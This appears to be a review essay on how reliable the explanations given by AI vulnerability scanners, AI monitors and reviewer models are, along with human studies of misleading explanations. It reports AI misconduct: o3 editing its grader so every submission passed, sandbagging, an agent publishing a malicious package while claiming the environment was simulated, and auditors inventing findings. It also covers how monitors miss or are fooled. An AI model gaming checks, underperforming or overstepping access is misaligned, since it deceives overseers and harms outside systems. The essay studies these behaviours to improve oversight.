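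Combining the two for Sonnet 5 gives 0.44 × 0.61 + 0.34, or about 61%, if no answer had both faults. This may be the source of the abstract's 60% figure. The same calculation gives at most 28% for the other three models, and the table doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones for any of them, so the 60% figure is best ignored.

### A stale comment, and a form that exposes it

Hu and colleagues' main example is a function called `evict_entry`, which drops an item from a cache (a store of recently used data). It first calls `cache_remove`, and the comment beside the call reads "removes entry e". The comment is out of date, since `cache_remove` only deletes the item's key from an index and releases no memory. Next, `evict_entry` lowers the count of places that still use the item. When the count reaches zero, it releases the item's name and the item itself, then passes the released name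 to a logging function, which is the use-after-free.

The model's verdict and the type of weakness it reported were right, but its explanation followed the comment. In that explanation, `cache_remove` had released the item, and lowering the count afterwards was the illegal use. A second model, acting as judge, accepted this. The finding would also pass most of the matching rules that researchers apply to scanners, because it has the right function and type of weakness. A developer who believed the explanation might move the call to `cache_remove` further down, but the logging function would still read released memory.

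Hu and colleagues' remedy, called VERA, makes the model fill in a form instead of writing freely. The form, a structured reasoning record, has four parts:

- the variables and memory operations that matter
- a step-by-step trace of how each piece of memory changes state, and on which path through the code
- a judgement on each type of weakness
- the verdict

Memory can be in one of three states: null, allocated or freed. A use-after-free is any access to freed memory, a double free is releasing freed memory again, and a leak is allocated memory that the program can no longer reach.

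VERA checks the form in eight stages, most of them with ordinary code rather than a language model. In the cache example, the model's form listed a release at `cache_remove` and a use at the count. A program compares this list with the source and finds that the two real releases and the later use by the logging function are missing. Another check finds nothing in the source that justifies marking the item as freed at `cache_remove`. Neither check requires anyone to know the right answer in advance, which is an advantage over Lu and colleagues' method, which works only on vulnerabilities that someone has already diagnosed.

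### Errors behind right and wrong verdicts

Hu and colleagues then ran VERA on six models and 851 pairs of functions, covering five weaknesses in the handling of memory and other resources. One might expect fewer errors behind right verdicts, but they found practically no difference. These are the shares of records that failed each check:

| What the record should do | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
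|---|---|---|
| List the relevant variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Refer only to paths it has declared | 23% | 22% |
| Trace the operations it has listed | 31% | 31% |
| Change memory states correctly | 39% | 39% |
| Reach a verdict that fits its own analysis | 64% | 59% |

A sixth check, for reliance on code that can never run, almost never failed. The table leaves out the two checks that depend mainly on a language model because they were unreliable. Those checks were for unsupported assumptions and for variables that share the same memory.

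The result means that a right verdict is no evidence of a clean record. It doesn't mean that half or more of the right verdicts had the wrong root cause, because a record that omits one irrelevant operation fails the first check even if everything it contains about the flaw is true. Most records failed at least one check. In one of Hu and colleagues' comparisons, VERA and a judge model agreed that 91% of records contained an error, so VERA alone must have found errors in at least that many. When nearly every record has a fault, checking for faults can't help much in telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

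The contradictions in the last row are more troubling because they bear directly on the verdict. In one record, Sonnet 5 set a variable to null, used it as a memory address in the next step, and then marked the code as free of null-pointer errors. A reviewer could catch this by reading two adjacent lines. The model might not have contradicted itself in ordinary prose, since some of the failures may come from filling in an unfamiliar form.

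Some of the models' reasoning apparently had little to do with the flaw. In 32% of 777 pairs, a model's records for the vulnerable and repaired versions failed exactly the same checks. All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 sound functions, compared with 37 real vulnerabilities that all six missed. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models react to code that looks dangerous and then make up an explanation to fit.

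A judge model that read free-text explanations missed 86.8% of the cases in which VERA's mechanical checks had found an error. There are two reasons to discount this number. The paper's table of agreement between VERA and the judges implies miss rates of at most about 59%, 66% and 78% for the three judge models. Also, according to the paper, the judge read free text while VERA read forms that the models wrote separately, so an error in a form, such as a reference to an undeclared path, may not have appeared in the prose. But in the cache example, the text the judge read did contain the error, and the judge accepted it, so the weakness is real even if 86.8% overstates it.

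### An audit with almost perfect scores

The most favourable results come from Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*. They tested four cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, on vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. They then graded the explanations for 251 functions by hand.

Each explanation received one score from 0 to 2 for correctness and another for comprehensiveness. Full marks for correctness required identifying the flaw's type, location and root cause. Full marks for comprehensiveness also required describing how an attacker could exploit the flaw or suggesting a repair. Haiku 4.5 got full marks on both for 235 of the 251 functions, or 93.6%. Across all four models, 875 of 986 explanations (89%) got full marks on both, and only 37 got zero for correctness.

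The researchers checked the explanations against the type, affected lines and patch description in each vulnerability's public record, much as Lu and colleagues did. Their standard for correctness looks strict, but one of their results is hard to reconcile with it. GPT-4.1 Mini missed about 24% of the vulnerabilities when given only the function, as it was when it wrote the graded explanations. In a sample of 251, it should therefore have called about 60 vulnerable functions safe. An explanation of why vulnerable code is safe cannot give the right root cause, yet only 22 of the model's explanations lost any marks for correctness.

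The sample may have contained unusually few of the misses. The prompt also asked for the explanation before the verdict, so the model may sometimes have described the flaw and then given the wrong verdict. The grading may also have been generous. One person did all of it, and Lira and colleagues acknowledge that the marks depend on individual judgement. A grader who has the public record can easily read the right cause into an explanation that only comes close to it.

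### Why the audits disagree

Differences in the samples account for much of the gap. Lira and colleagues used only vulnerable functions, so a model that always answers "vulnerable" would have scored perfectly on detection. They did not test whether a model would give the same explanation for the repaired version. Lu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues did test this, and the models often failed. Hu and colleagues also restricted their hand audit to use-after-free flaws, which are hard to explain from a fragment of code because the release and the later use may be far apart.

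The audits also use different standards. Lu and colleagues and Lira and colleagues compared an explanation with a known cause, while VERA compares every entry in a record with the code. This difference explains an apparent contradiction about wrong verdicts. By the subtraction above, about 98% of wrong verdicts in Lu and colleagues' data had mismatched explanations, against 30% of right ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found no difference between right and wrong verdicts. An answer that calls vulnerable code safe will almost by definition fail to match the root cause, but it can still list the variables correctly, and an answer with the right verdict can list them badly.

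Missing context explains some of the bad results. Confirming that a program never releases a resource requires checking every path on which it might. When Hu and colleagues showed models only part of the code, the models flagged 75% of the real cases of this weakness and 73% of the sound functions. Some records included a release that did not appear in the source.

But context can't explain why Lira and colleagues' scores were so high, because the graded explanations came from models that saw only a single function. The high scores are odd given the paper's own introductory example. In libgit2, a library for working with Git repositories, one function can report success while returning an empty pointer, which another function then uses without checking. Lira and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the first function alone whether its behaviour is unsafe. If many of their 251 functions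 were like this, the models could not have derived the full cause of those vulnerabilities from the code they saw, and would have had to guess well or remember the published vulnerability.

Lira and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that models relied on memory from training. Hu and colleagues tried to test for this by adding vulnerabilities published after the models' training, and found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the test measured faults in a form, not whether a model can name a famous bug.

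More context did not reliably help models detect vulnerabilities in Lira and colleagues' tests. When they added the functions that the target function calls, GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate fell from 74% to 54% on the same 237 functions. The two strongest models, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, showed no significant change.

The code and the marking scheme, which differed between studies, evidently affect the scores more than the model's version does. Lu and colleagues' average includes some very weak models, but in the earlier version of their paper they also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a separate set of functions. With a simple prompt, it both flagged the code and gave the right cause for 70% of the vulnerable functions. Haiku 4.5, the cheaper model of the same generation, got full marks for correctness on 97% of Lira and colleagues' functions. Sonnet 5, which is newer than both, named the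 right weakness for only 13% of Hu and colleagues' vulnerable functions.

Lu and colleagues' result is the closest of the three to an error rate for explanations, but its denominator is unclear. The 93.6% figure shows that a good model can often describe a documented flaw when there is one, but a developer with a new finding doesn't yet know whether the flaw is real.

### What newer models are likely to change

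None of these audits covers the strongest models of late 2026, and the older results in Lu and colleagues' set are surely out of date. The largest improvement will probably come from letting models open other files. An agent that can do so could have read `cache_remove` and found that it releases nothing, provided that it checked the code instead of relying on the comment. Lu and colleagues report reasoning F1-scores of 78% to 81% for coding agents, compared with Sonnet 4.5's best score of 76% in the earlier version of the paper.

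Snyk's test of AI scanners included GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that Hu and colleagues also used. The model named the right class for 81% of the vulnerabilities when it could search whole applications, but the right type for only 13% when Hu and colleagues gave it isolated code. Access to the whole application probably explains part of the difference, but the two tests also used different flaws.

Training models to give better reasons also helps somewhat. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write its analysis as a graph in which every step must cite the earlier steps it depends on, and rewarded it for complete graphs and correct conclusions. Its reasoning F1-score under the basic prompt rose from 54% to 71%. Almost all of that gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of vulnerable functions it flagged with the right cause rose only from 54% to 58%. When the prompt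 named the weakness, training raised that share much more, from 43% to 70%.

Better models should therefore produce fewer mismatched explanations, but those that remain may be harder to spot. A reviewer can easily check for an invented variable name, but has to read another function to find the error in an explanation like the one in the cache example, which names the right function and type of weakness and is supported by a comment in the source.

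## Tests of AI monitors and of models that check other tools

Most tests of AI monitors score only the monitor's verdict. People have labelled whether the AI system misbehaved, but usually nobody has written down a correct explanation to compare with the monitor's. Researchers who audit vulnerability explanations can compare them with a known bug. The closest figure to an error rate for monitors' reasons comes from a test on physics solutions, in which more than half of the correct flags identified the wrong step.

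One possible remedy is to have a second model check the tool's reasons. In several studies from 2026, models acting as reviewers often accepted claims that they could have refuted from the material they were given.

### Tests that score only the flag

METR (2025) built a test set called MALT from 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. Some agents cheated to get a good score (reward hacking), and others deliberately did worse than they could (sandbagging). People reviewed 2,690 of the records by hand, and METR scored its monitors on those. At a threshold where monitors wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless records, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones.

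In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one record, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass. Every auditor that read this record flagged it.

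These catch rates measure how often the auditors' verdicts match METR's human labels, without scoring the auditors' reasons. They treat reward hacking and sandbagging separately, so a catch implies roughly the right category, like a scanner warning that names the right broad class of weakness. But an auditor that flagged the o3 record because of a harmless command elsewhere in it would still get full credit.

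The sandbagging results also rest on artificial cases. METR found no severe natural examples, so it instructed a model to sandbag and had another model remove the instructions from the first model's reasoning. METR warns that the resulting examples are often obvious.

A 5% false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose agents sandbag in 100 of 10,000 records. An auditor that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 80 correct flags and 495 false ones. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. A reviewer sorting the 575 flags will probably start with the auditor's explanations, so their quality matters even when the verdict is wrong.

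### Reasons behind false alarms

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes some of the reasons that monitors gave. The researchers asked six open-source models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics. In each prompt they planted a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. A monitor then read the model's reasoning and answer and decided whether the model had misbehaved, for example by following the hint.

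In one case, the hint was a piece of code implying that the answer was C. The model worked through an ethics question and correctly answered D. The monitor, GPT-4o mini, flagged the answer because the model had explained its steps, "effectively exposing chain-of-thought reasoning", and because D conflicted with the code. Whether the model explained its steps is irrelevant to whether it cheated, and it was right to ignore the code. The first reason may come from the monitor's instructions, since one version of them lists "chain-of-thought leakage" among the things to look for.

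In another case, a model worked through the reactions in a chemistry question step by step and chose B, although the hint pointed to C. The monitor reported "a lot of circular thinking without logic". This description was partly fair because the model was clearly unsure, but its uncertainty was not misbehaviour.

In the oddest case, the question's metadata contained a hint that the answer was C. The model identified a conflict between the hint and its own analysis, raised the possibility that the metadata was wrong, and kept its answer, B. The monitor reported that the model had relied on the metadata. A reviewer could refute this by comparing the model's answer with the hint, but not by reading the monitor's rationale alone.

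In all three cases, both the verdict and the reason were wrong. Yang and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations and did not count how often such reasons occurred.

They did estimate how often the monitor was oversensitive, but their formula wrongly treats two rates as independent. It multiplies the share of answers that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its original answer. Suppose models follow the hint 20% of the time and a perfect monitor flags exactly those answers. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.8, or 16% oversensitivity, although the monitor raised no false alarms.

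The monitor was still oversensitive. For Qwen3-14B, the product was 54.7%, so the monitor must have flagged at least that share of its answers. Models switched to the hinted answer only about 20% to 27% of the time, so at least a quarter of Qwen3-14B's answers were flagged even though the model had not switched.

Yang and colleagues then trained a monitor to write fuller reports, with a category, quotations and a rationale. They trained it on pairs of reports about the same text, teaching it to prefer the report with the right verdict to the one with the wrong verdict. This training would favor a report with the right verdict even if its rationale was irrelevant. Their score for the finished monitor also counted only misses and false alarms.

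Training a model on simple scores can make its explanations worse. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or describe conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. They also had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms rare.

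### Asking monitors to quote evidence

Requiring a monitor to quote the text that supports its verdict seems a sensible way to get better reasons. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 22 models with 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair contained a harmless response and a misbehaving one to the same task. The monitor gave only a verdict in one format, and in the other it also had to quote evidence whenever it flagged a response.

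For open violations, such as complying with a harmful request, monitors that had to quote evidence missed fewer cases but raised far more false alarms. The researchers suggest that the requirement encourages monitors to read too much into text that is easy to quote. Requiring quotes helped little with sycophancy, where a model gives in to a hint or to social pressure. Monitors still missed many of these cases, possibly because the misbehaviour was spread across the response and no single passage showed it.

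The researchers did not score the quotations. They state that the benchmark tests whether monitors detect misbehaviour, not whether they locate it or attribute it to the right cause. For the sycophancy cases, they could have checked whether the monitor identified the right cause. They kept only cases in which a model answered correctly without a hint and wrongly with it, so they knew the hint had caused each wrong answer.

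The researchers also trained a small model on examples of secure and insecure code. Its miss rate on similar code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on code that exploited loopholes in the task rose to 86%. The model had probably learned to recognise insecure code without learning much about misbehaviour in general. Even a perfect score on one type of case is therefore weak evidence that a monitor understands what it flags.

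### Finding the exact mistake

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) scored both the monitor's flag and where it located the error. They had three leading models write numbered, step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Physicists and AI models then looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a mistake.

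Eight monitors read the solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. These are the average results for the 107 faulty solutions:

| What the monitor did | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Named the right step** | 26% | 38% |
| **Named an earlier step** | 15% | 11% |
| **Named a later step** | 21% | 35% |
| **Named no step** | 38% | 17% |

Without the answer, the monitors flagged about 62% of the faulty solutions but named the right step in only 26% of all faulty solutions. They therefore named the wrong step in about 58% of the solutions they correctly flagged. With the answer, they flagged more solutions but still named the wrong step in about 55% of those they correctly flagged.

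These figures probably overstate the problem, because the first false step is often debatable. When the physicists and the AI annotators both named a step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. On the 19 solutions where everyone agreed, the monitors did better, naming the right step 38% of the time without the answer and 63% with it. But a monitor can name the right step and still misidentify the error in it, and Yeadon and colleagues did not score that.

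### When the monitor has the answer

People who test a monitor on exam questions have the correct answers and may be tempted to give them to the monitor. Yeadon and colleagues gave monitors the answer and told them it was known to be correct, but warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, rose from 64% to 80%. But a simple program that flags every solution whose final answer differs from the correct one would score 89% without reading any of the reasoning.

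The share of wrong-answer solutions that the monitors flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained a mistake, the share fell by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. The study is therefore good evidence that the answer did not noticeably help monitors find mistakes in such solutions, but not that it made them worse at finding them.

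Most of the 24 mistakes were also minor, and only two undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down", but it argued that the amplitude would decrease, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

Yeadon and colleagues got much clearer results by changing only the answer that monitors were told was correct. When this was the faulty solution's own wrong answer, the share of faulty solutions that monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact mistake unaided. It passed the solution in 98 of these cases (55%) when given the false answer, but in only two when given the true one. The false answer also misled better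 monitors. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of these faulty solutions with no answer and 19% with the false one.

They also gave monitors sound solutions along with a wrong answer presented as correct, and the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitors blamed a step within the argument rather than the final answer, though those steps were sound as far as the labels show. The change in the supplied answer had caused these flags, but the monitors gave specific, false reasons for them, so the explanations were neither correct nor faithful.

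Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a trusted answer is not irrational if the answer is usually right. But they judged that 16 of the 99 reference answers they examined were wrong or physically defective, so an evaluator could easily give a monitor a false answer by accident.

### Alarms and assurances from a scanner

A model that reviews code may also rely too much on another tool. For *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) wrote a static analyser for C and C++. It lists the risky operations in a function, the safety checks that always run before each one, and what the function does not guarantee. They then gave models various notes from the analyser and had them audit vulnerable functions and their repaired versions.

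The study had six conditions. In one, the model got no notes. In three, it got true notes, which covered all the risky operations, only those the repair affected, or only the rest. In the other two, Liu and Gao fabricated notes. For a false assurance, they wrote that a missing check was present, and for a false alarm, they wrote that a check added by the repair was missing. They compared these with true notes about the same operations, to separate the effect of a false note from that of having any note. The study covered 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

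True notes raised accuracy by two points, which is within the margin of error. False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points for deepseek-chat and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In their written answers, the models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

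Liu and Gao note that an alarm can do little to change the verdict of a model that already calls nearly every function vulnerable, so part of this difference could reflect the model's leaning rather than how closely it checks the notes. They therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, relative to true notes. In a replication on seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts 16 points further than false alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24 points). They caution that this measure reduces the effect of the model's leaning but doesn't remove it, and that they tested only isolated C and C++ functions.

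Assurances may also be harder to verify. To refute a false alarm, a model only has to find the check, but to refute a false assurance, it has to read enough of the function to be confident that the check is missing. This could explain some of the difference even if models were no more inclined to trust assurances than alarms.

Wrong explanations often include both a claim that one thing is at fault and a claim that another is fine. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the flaw in `get_conn_text`, it blamed the `sprintf` call and described the `strncpy` call, which contained the flaw, as good practice. A model reviewing that explanation would need to question the claim about `strncpy`, but Liu and Gao's results suggest that it might examine only the claim about `sprintf`.

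An AI agent's reasoning can also contain a false assurance. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models got into outside systems describes a security exercise that was supposed to be offline. A configuration error gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet, where it published a malicious software package while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the record of this incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Hall and Thompson quote a similar warning from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

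Letting monitors read an agent's reasoning can also help them catch harm. In another of the four incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the harm if the agent had not noticed it and described it in its reasoning.

### A jury that accepted an impossible overflow

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether models can judge a security explanation when they have all the information they need. Three open-weight models analysed code for vulnerabilities. A jury of three OpenAI models then read the code, the analysis, the final answer and a reference answer, and chose a grade of correct, partially correct or incorrect by majority vote.

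One analysis concerned a program that stores two copies of a piece of text. The program measures the text with `strlen`, which counts the characters before the first zero byte. It reserves twice that number of bytes plus one, writes the first copy with `strcpy` and appends the second with `strcat`. The model claimed that a zero byte in the middle of the text would make `strlen` return too small a number, and that the copies would therefore overflow the reserved space.

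The analysis is wrong because `strcpy` and `strcat` stop at the same zero byte as `strlen`. If the text is "abc", a zero byte and then "def", `strlen` returns 3 and the program reserves 7 bytes. Each copy contains only "abc", so the two copies and the final zero byte fit exactly. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but both human reviewers rejected it.

The jury was generally lenient. Of 34 analyses that human reviewers had labelled incorrect, it called only four incorrect. Its grades for DeepSeek-14B, one of the three models, matched the human labels in 42% of cases, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched them in 53%.

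Li and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p* is the share of cases in which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade, then

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if two graders agree on 42% of cases and would agree on 32% by chance, kappa is 0.10 / 0.68, or about 0.15. The jury's kappa with the human labels was between 0.16 and 0.29 for the three models, which researchers conventionally call slight to fair agreement. Two people who graded DeepSeek-14B's analyses had a kappa of 0.56, so the task was hard for people too. But they agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them.

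Li and colleagues tried a stricter grading scheme that required the jury to quote code for every condition the vulnerability depended on. The jury then called almost no analysis correct. As in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, asking for quotations made the graders more likely to find fault without making them much better at telling good cases from bad ones.

### What a second model can add

A jury works best when its members make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three jurors wrongly accepts 30% of bad explanations. A majority vote accepts about 22% if their errors are independent, but still accepts 30% if all three always make the same errors. Li and colleagues' jurors all came from one company, and their unanimous vote on the impossible overflow is consistent with shared blind spots.

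How the second model checks seems to matter more than the number of models. Liu and Gao tried several instructions meant to make auditors less trusting. The best one, which presented assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions they first studied, but the gain did not replicate on new functions.

They had more success when they added a separate step. The model checked each of the analyser's notes against the code and was then shown which ones it had refuted. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. VERA also checks claims one by one, and it found many errors that judge models missed.

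The order in which a monitor sees the evidence may also matter. Yeadon and colleagues' monitors named the right step most often, in 42% of faulty solutions, when they gave a verdict without the answer and could then revise it. Someone who uses a second model to review a finding could similarly have that model examine the code before reading the first tool's explanation, although none of these studies tested this.

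Checking claims one at a time can miss a misleading explanation, because most of its claims may be true. The `sprintf` call in `get_conn_text` does write without a bounds check, so a second model would be right to confirm that claim. To discover that the explanation was wrong, the model would also have to reject the assurance about `strncpy` or find the out-of-bounds read itself.

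## Experiments that give people right advice with a wrong explanation

Models that review another tool's reasons often accept false ones. Researchers could test whether people do better by giving them right advice with a wrong explanation and asking whether the explanation is wrong. The main experiments that gave people such advice instead measured whether they followed it, what they learned from it, or how well they could predict the AI, so they don't provide a detection rate.

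Few experiments have paired right advice with wrong explanations. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) sorted earlier research on AI-assisted decisions and listed only three. Participants in the experiments below identified birds, buildings and patterns in curves. None of the experiments used program code or an AI monitor, so the results apply to code review only by analogy.

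### Why people might not check a reason

One account is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. On this account, a developer who reads that a `sprintf` call lacks a bounds check accepts the claim without weighing it, because a tool seems to have done that already. Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not report. The explanation of `get_conn_text`, which left out the `strncpy` call, could lead to both errors.

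Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat the failure to check advice as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes the advice easier to verify. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Their overreliance changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. If people deferred to machines out of fixed habit, the money would not have made a difference, so the results favour the authors' view, at least for mazes.

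Suppose 30% of a tool's explanations are wrong, and a developer who believes a wrong one loses an hour on the wrong repair. A check that always catches the error saves an average of 18 minutes per explanation (0.3 × 60), so it is worth doing if it takes less time than that. But a reviewer who only decides whether a finding is real gains almost nothing by checking the explanation behind a right verdict, because the decision would be the same either way. If the cost account is right, reviewers who only sort findings will check explanations less often than developers who repair the code, though none of the experiments below tested this.

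### Reasons without content

People sometimes accept a reason that contains no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues described an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a photocopier. An experimenter asked each of them to let her or him go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copier. These are the shares who agreed:

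| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small request (5 pages)** | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| **Large request (20 pages)** | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for the small request, but no better than giving no reason for the large one. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script, agreeing to requests that come with a reason, until a request is inconvenient enough to make them think. This fits the cost account quite well.

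Only about 15 people heard each version of the small request. The experiment also measured how often people complied, and someone could have noticed that the reason was silly but stepped aside out of politeness.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had 30 people use a prototype that recommended food and gave a real explanation, an empty one or none. Those who got empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who got real ones. With 30 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and trust ratings don't show whether anyone noticed that an explanation was empty.

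Some templated messages are close to Langer's empty reason. Semgrep's sample message "Creating a buffer using size" only restates what the flagged line does. The message about unvalidated passwords is more useful because it names the check the rule looked for and explains how to add it. But it doesn't help the developer tell a true finding from a false one, and by the tenth finding it adds nothing new, so it is nearly an empty reason for believing a finding.

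If the contrast between small and large requests also holds for code, developers would tend to accept a stock message when the repair is one line and examine it when the repair takes a lot of work. Explanations from language models are harder to compare with Langer's because they contain many specific claims that a reader could check.

### Right answers about birds, with wrong reasons

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested wrong explanations that have content. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) They asked 136 people to identify 12 birds from photographs. For each bird, participants first named the species on their own, then saw the AI's answer, had to click a button to reveal its explanation, and answered again.

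The AI was right about six of the 12 birds. The researchers chose the birds so that the explanation was correct for three of the six right answers and three of the six wrong ones. They gave participants a short quiz beforehand and used the scores to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

Sixty-nine of the participants read explanations in words. In one example from *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, the AI correctly identified a Cerulean Warbler but gave the explanation "this is a small bird with a white belly and a grey head". Cerulean Warblers do not have grey heads. The other 67 participants saw the three photographs that the AI's image features ranked as most similar. For a bird that the AI correctly identified as a Nashville Warbler, these showed a Painted Bunting,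 a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart. The photographs had no species names on them, so participants had to recognise the mismatch by eye.

The researchers called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong species. This is the usual meaning of "correct" when the AI's answer was right, but when it was wrong, a "correct" explanation may accurately describe a different bird from the one being identified. An "incorrect" set of three example images may also accurately show which photographs the AI found similar.

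### Three measures of reliance

Morrison and colleagues used two existing measures of how well people combine their own judgement with an AI's:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person kept the first answer.

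They then added a measure of their own, *deception of reliance*, which compares correct and incorrect explanations. For either kind of reliance, it is

deception of reliance = reliance with correct explanations − reliance with incorrect explanations

When the AI was wrong, experts who saw example images stuck to their own right answer in 29% of cases if all three photographs showed the species the AI had named, and in 57% if the photographs clashed with the AI's answer. Three matching pictures of the wrong bird were evidently persuasive. These figures are the experts' relative self-reliance with correct and incorrect explanations, so the deception of reliance is 0.29 − 0.57, or −0.28. An explanation counted as "correct" if it fitted the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong, so the result is about wrong verdicts that look well supported.

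A combined measure takes the square root of the sum of the two squared differences. For the same experts, the difference in relative AI reliance was 0.16, so the combined figure is √(0.16² + 0.28²), or 0.32. This figure is hard to interpret because squaring removes the signs, so it mixes a case where correct explanations helped people with one where correct explanations misled them.

### Taking up right advice

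Relative AI reliance, the only measure that concerns right advice, is how often people switch to the AI's right answer. With example images, non-experts switched 26 percentage points more often when the explanation was correct than when it was wrong (p = 0.01). For experts the gap was 16 points, with weaker evidence (p = 0.10).

With explanations in words, the gap for non-experts was only 3 points, indistinguishable from zero. Morrison and colleagues do not state the gap for experts, but their combined figure of 0.11 and self-reliance difference of 0.09 imply that it was about 6 points. Their regression suggests that this gap was in the opposite direction, with experts following right advice slightly less often when the explanation was correct. They conclude that correct explanations in words helped non-experts more than experts, which seems to be partly because they did not help experts.

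The birds with correct explanations were not the same birds as those with incorrect ones, which affects some of the results. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same 136 people by whether they preferred to take in information as words or as pictures. Those who preferred words ended up with 64% of birds right when the written explanation was correct and 51% when it was not. But the birds with wrong explanations were already harder for them. Before seeing any advice, they had got 44% of the first set right and 35% of the second, which accounts for about 8 of the 12.5 points of difference.

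Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Some used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", some used "might be" or "appears to be", and some used neither. Tone had no measurable effect on either kind of reliance. Each participant saw only one bird for each combination of tone, answer and explanation, so the study could have missed a small effect. Still, adding "might be" to a doubtful explanation may do little to make people check it.

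### Did anyone notice?

When the AI's advice was right, people may have disbelieved the wrong explanations, although the name "deception of reliance" suggests that they believed them. In 90% of the cases where the AI was right and the example images were wrong, the images did not all show the same species. Morrison and colleagues think that people saw this inconsistency and stopped relying on the AI, which would mean that they doubted correct answers because of the explanations.

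However, people can rely less on advice without noticing an error in the explanation. Three birds of different kinds support an answer less well than three of the same kind, and a person can find them unconvincing without concluding that the explanation is wrong. The 26-point gap therefore measures a change in reliance, not how often people noticed the error.

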